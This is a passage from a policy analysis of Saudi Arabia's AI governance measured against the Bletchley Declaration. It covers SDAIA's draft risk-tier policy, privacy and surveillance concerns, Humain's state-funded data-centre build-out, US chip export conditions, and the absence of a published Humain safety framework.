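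SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy would go much further. The authority consulted on the draft for a month from 3 April 2026. The draft sorts AI systems into four tiers, from minimal to critical risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation on draft Responsible Artificial* (2026). It would ban the release of critical-risk systems. The provider of a high-risk system would have to send SDAIA a safety report and test results, and wait for SDAIA to accredit them before releasing the system. SDAIA could also suspend systems in these two tiers and act against providers that broke the rules. Large companies and organisations in high-risk sectors would have to comply first.

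The draft also includes registration for some systems, audits for high-risk ones and labels showing how well a provider meets ethical standards, according to Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026). Developers would have to watermark all AI outputs and build in features that help users understand how a model reaches its decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation on draft Responsible AI* (2026). The requirement to help users understand decisions would be hard to meet in full for frontier models, since nobody fully understands them.

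If SDAIA adopts and enforces these rules, Saudi Arabia will have a much stronger claim to have kept its promise on risk-based policy. A review before release is close to what the Declaration's endorsers wanted from safety testing. How much it achieves would depend on whether a frontier model counts as high-risk because of what it can do, or only when someone uses it in a sensitive field such as medicine. It would also depend on whether SDAIA has staff who can tell a good safety test from a poor one, which is again a problem of testing capability.

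The OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026) still listed the policy as "proposed or under development" on 8 September 2026. The entry classifies the policy as binding but says it should become more enforceable once supporting regulations exist. It already credits the policy with early results, such as greater awareness of AI governance. For now, the policy is evidence of what SDAIA intends, and no developer has to follow it.

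### International partnerships

Saudi Arabia has been quick to join international bodies on AI. At the New Delhi summit, Alghamdi announced that the country had become the first Arab member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, the Saudi Gazette (2026) reported. The OECD now hosts the partnership, which began as a G7 initiative and has more than 40 member countries. Alghamdi linked membership to extending the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East, which would be a real contribution if SDAIA collected and shared incident reports.

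SDAIA has also joined UNESCO's global network of AI supervisors, according to Okaz. Members share case studies and training materials, and plan to develop common tools for oversight. At its first meeting, in Paris, the network discussed its terms of reference, its work plans and a Dutch proposal for organising subgroups. Membership could help SDAIA prepare for the supervisory powers in its draft policy, but the aims that Okaz describes do not include joint testing of frontier models.

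The UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Riyadh, from 14 to 17 September 2026, was the most visible of these activities. Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تحذر من مخاطر تسارع الذكاء الاصطناعي دون حوكمة* (2026) reports that about 16,500 people registered, compared with an early forecast of 1,200, and that around 60 ministers and heads of delegation attended a closed session. Alghamdi warned at the forum that it is dangerous to give AI systems important decisions without enough oversight. He added that the aim was to match innovation with governance that preserves the human role, not to slow innovation down.

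His warning comes closer than most Saudi statements on AI to the concern about loss of control. Refusing to slow innovation is compatible with the Declaration, whose endorsers favoured a "pro-innovation" approach. Safety and innovation conflict only when a system fails a safety test and its developer wants to release it anyway. In that case, SDAIA's draft policy would put safety first, at least for high-risk systems.

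### Privacy and state surveillance

Saudi Arabia has a binding privacy law, the Personal Data Protection Law, which the government issued in 2021 and began enforcing fully in September 2024. The law, enforced by SDAIA, gives people rights over their data and sets conditions for sending data abroad. CMS considers it directly relevant to training and running AI systems.

The law is weaker as a check on the state. Public bodies can process personal data without consent when they need to for security purposes. The regulator, SDAIA, is also not independent, since it answers to the prime minister and promotes the use of AI across government.

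The best-known criticism of Saudi surveillance concerns spyware. In October 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded that an operator linked to Saudi Arabia had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, with Pegasus, which can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. After newspapers published wider allegations about Pegasus in July 2021, a Saudi official denied that any organization in the kingdom had used such software to monitor calls and said Saudi policy did not condone the practice.

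In 2019, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International criticised Absher, the Saudi government's app for public services, for letting male guardians permit or block women's travel abroad. The interior ministry defended the app as a service for everyone, including women and elderly people. That August, the government changed the rules so that women aged 21 and over could travel without a guardian's permission.

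Both cases predate the Declaration and neither involved frontier AI, so they are not breaches of it. But they show why a data protection law with a security exception is limited evidence that the state restrains itself. SDAIA could offer better evidence by using its risk framework, which covers government bodies and lists spying among harmful uses. The framework's worked example so far is an assistant for writing office reports. A full published assessment of a police or border-control system would be a harder test of the framework.

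## The state-funded build-out of AI computing

The Saudi state regulates AI through SDAIA and builds it through Humain, a company PIF launched in May 2025. Humain develops ALLaM, the country's best-known language model, and is building data centres for itself and for foreign AI companies. So far its plans are much larger than anything it has finished. The plans matter for the Bletchley Declaration because a country with enough computing can train frontier models or host the companies that do.

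### From SDAIA to Humain

SDAIA originally both set national AI strategy and developed models. In 2020 it published a national strategy for data and AI, which aimed to attract about $20 billion of investment by 2030. Its researchers later built ALLaM, a family of language models for Arabic and English, and IBM began offering one of them on its platform in 2024.

Humain has since taken over ALLaM. It has added Humain Chat, a chatbot, and Humain One, a product for businesses, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). SDAIA kept the policy work, including the national risk framework and the seat at AI summits.

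SDAIA should find it easier to regulate AI now that it no longer has a model of its own to protect. But the crown prince, who chairs SDAIA's board, was also Humain's chairman when it launched. If SDAIA used its draft policy to block a Humain model, it could be acting against a company led by its own chairman.

On 1 November 2026 the oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51% (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI and computing assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). PIF and Aramco had signed non-binding terms in October 2025 (Al-Eqtisadiah, *"أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال*, 2026). Humain is still a state company because the Saudi government and PIF own nearly all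 of Aramco.

### Built, financed and announced capacity

Saudi Arabia's data-centre capacity, measured by the electrical power available to computers, grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures in Hancock's Fortune article *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026). These figures cover the whole country, so they do not show how much AI computing Humain has running.

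Hancock gives Humain's targets as 1.9 GW of AI computing by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. The 2030 target is four times what the country had in early 2026. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in November Humain was using a higher 2030 figure of 3 GW. Humain may have raised the target when Aramco joined, or the two figures may measure different things, such as computing equipment and whole data centres.

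Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October 2026 Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh, with an option to expand it to 200 MW, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain has also awarded an early contract for infrastructure work on a 6 GW campus. That capacity is about equal to Humain's entire target for 2034, but the campus is far from finished.

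The November loans are firmer evidence because a lender has agreed to provide money for a stated purpose. The state's National Infrastructure Fund will lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' investor analysis, *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), reports that up to $293 million is for about 25 MW of chips, and the other $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW of computing. The loans do not pay for chips for the remaining 975 MW, and neither side has disclosed how much Humain has borrowed so far.

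In October 2026 Humain also announced an expanded partnership with Nvidia, the American chip designer, for up to 84 MW of AI capacity. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes two phases. Humain would start with 14 MW, or about 6,000 Blackwell chips, in late 2026 and add 70 MW, or about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, in 2027. The second phase still depends on final agreements.

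| Project | Capacity | Stage in late 2026 | Share of 1.9 GW | Share of 3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part of the Oxagon campus | 100 MW | Under construction | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Chips covered by the November loan | About 25 MW | Loan signed | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Nvidia expansion | Up to 84 MW | Announced, with 70 MW awaiting final agreements | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Riyadh data centre | 100 MW | Seeking a contractor | 5.3% | 3.3% |
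| Data centre for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | About 500 MW | Announced | 26% | 17% |
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW | Announced | 53% | 33% |

The rows should not be added together, because some of these chips may go into the data centres listed separately. EconoTimes notes that Humain did not say whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets or is additional to them.

If the Nvidia deal does count, its 84 MW would supply 4.4% of the 1.9 GW target, or 2.8% of the 3 GW one. An unnamed American customer is to take 50 MW, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) also reports. That would leave Humain with 34 MW, or 1.8% of the lower target.

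### Money and war

The chip loan is about $11.7 million per megawatt. At that rate, chips for 1.9 GW would cost about $22 billion, more than eight times the cash Aramco is contributing in 2026. The loan may cover only part of the chips' price, so the total could be much higher.

PIF is unlikely to cover the full cost. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF has been explicit that its companies must rely less on state money. Humain is seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data-centre fund, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said he wants to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Davis warned that if Humain listed then, most of its construction spending would still be ahead.

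Demand is also uncertain. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI computing, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, half the capacity under construction there, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Nexithon Technologies describes the agreement as the first real sign of demand, but notes that it gives little indication of who would use several gigawatts.

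The war with Iran is another risk for expensive, fixed sites that rely on imported equipment. Hancock reports that Humain told Bloomberg in September 2026 that it was still on schedule. A company looking for investors has reason to say so, and whether the Oxagon and Riyadh sites open on time will be better evidence.

### Conditions on American chips

Humain's plans depend on American chips, and the US government decides how many it can buy. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and the UAE's G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At the ratio of chips to power in the first phase of Humain's October deal, 35,000 chips would use about 80 MW. Humain would need many more approvals to reach even 1.9 GW.

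The approval came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify. According to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025), the department said its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was discussing the requirements with the two companies and would monitor compliance. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the requirements a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish the details.

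In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members have easier access to controlled American technology, but Saudi Arabia still had no such status in September. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates, who analysed the Bletchley summit in 2023, told Hancock that Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

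A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restores licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, including Group D:4, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Saudi Arabia has long been in D:4, which the United States uses for concerns about missile technology, so Humain should still need licences.

The rule also applies after the chips arrive, requiring an operator to have a licence if its data centre provides significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips would reach it. Operators must also check who owns their customers,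 so Humain could not serve a large Chinese developer by renting to a subsidiary in a third country.

The US restrictions on data centres are partly about AI safety in the Bletchley sense. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that advanced models could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But the restrictions depend on who the customer is rather than whether its model is safe. An American company could train a model in Riyadh without testing it for dangerous capabilities and still comply.

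None of the published conditions requires Humain or its customers to test models, report dangerous capabilities or keep a safety framework. The unpublished reporting requirements could include such duties, but the department's reference to security and its other chip rules suggest that the requirements mainly concern diversion of the hardware and access to it.

### Does Humain develop frontier AI?

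Most of the customers Humain has announced would run their own models on its computers. They include the American company in the Nvidia deal, Nebius at Oxagon, and xAI. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42* reports that xAI is to be the first customer of the 500 MW data centre. Hosting AI developers does not make Humain a developer, and the Declaration sets no separate expectations for companies that supply computing.

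Humain's own models do not appear to rival the leading general-purpose systems. Abdel Azim reports that PIF and Aramco describe Humain's ALLaM as one of the most powerful multimodal Arabic models in the world, which compares it only with other Arabic models. The version behind Humain Chat at its launch in August 2025 had 34 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released an open model with 671 billion the previous December, though size is only a rough guide to ability.

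The answer is less clear if "today's most advanced models" in the Declaration means those of November 2023. The first phase of the Nvidia deal would give Humain about 6,000 Blackwell chips. Each can perform roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice. Together the chips would perform about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with that much computation poses systemic risk. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as much to train GPT-4, the leading model when governments met at Bletchley.

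Humain could therefore soon have enough computing to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about six weeks if it used all of those chips, though it would also need the data and the researchers. Matching current leaders would take far more chips, since xAI was already using a cluster of about 200,000 in 2025.

This could change as Humain expands. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's plans with the company in May 2025 included infrastructure for "sovereign" AI models, which a country develops under its own control. Nexithon Technologies says Humain could use empty data centres to train and run its own models until customers arrive. If customers are slow to come, Humain will have more reason to train larger models itself.

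### Humain's safety practice

SDAIA has published some documentation for ALLaM. Its researchers described the early models in a 2024 technical paper, and it later released a version with 7 billion parameters that anyone could download. That version's model card, a short document published with a model, includes test scores and warnings about limitations. These documents mainly cover general ability in Arabic and English, which is useful to a business choosing a chatbot, but the Declaration's expectations concern potentially harmful capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

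A safety framework would address those capabilities more directly. METR had found none from Humain by December 2025. The company may have published one since, but PIF and Aramco did not mention one in November 2026, when they announced their deal and described Humain's models, data centres and plans for growth.

Like Humain, G42 is a state-backed Gulf company that hosts computing for others, and it received the same chip approval on the same day. G42 has published a safety policy, so Humain cannot easily argue that such policies are only for American laboratories.

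Humain has a better argument that it is not yet a frontier developer, so the Declaration's expectations do not yet apply to it. But a company needs to set its limits before it trains a dangerous model. Humain could publish a short policy now, for example promising to test whether any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to withhold the model if its safeguards fail. This would require very little of the company while its models are small.

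### Does the build-out conflict with the Declaration?

Critics could argue that the spending conflicts with Saudi Arabia's endorsement of the declaration. Since accepting in 2023 that frontier AI could be catastrophic, the kingdom has put billions of dollars into the computing that developers need to make such systems more capable, but it has not created a public body to test them. The Middle East Institute describes the Gulf as the main place where the United States is expanding its computing to stay ahead of China. On that view, Saudi money is helping to speed up the race between the two countries, which leaves less time for the safety research that governments promised to support.

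The Declaration gives no grounds for accusing Saudi Arabia of a breach, because its endorsers welcomed AI development and set no limit on chips, data centres or the size of training runs. The United States and China endorsed the same text while building far more computing capacity than Saudi Arabia. Much of the Saudi capacity may also go to ordinary uses, such as industrial applications at Aramco. When chips are scarce, those that Nvidia sells to Riyadh might otherwise have gone to a data centre in Texas, so Saudi purchases may increase the world's computing capacity by less than their total.

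The Saudi state attaches conditions to its money, but the ones it has made public are not about safety. According to Nexithon Technologies, the National Infrastructure Fund's published lending criteria cover location, access to cables, reliability, energy efficiency and contracted demand. Hancock reports that Humain plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion, which Amin has said will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom.

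The state could ask for safety measures in the same way. Its lender could require large tenants to publish a safety framework, and Humain could put the same requirement in its hosting contracts. This would require nothing new of some customers, such as xAI, which joined the Seoul commitments and has published a framework. Humain could also set aside 1% of the Nvidia expansion for safety research, or about 270 chips, which is more than most university laboratories have.
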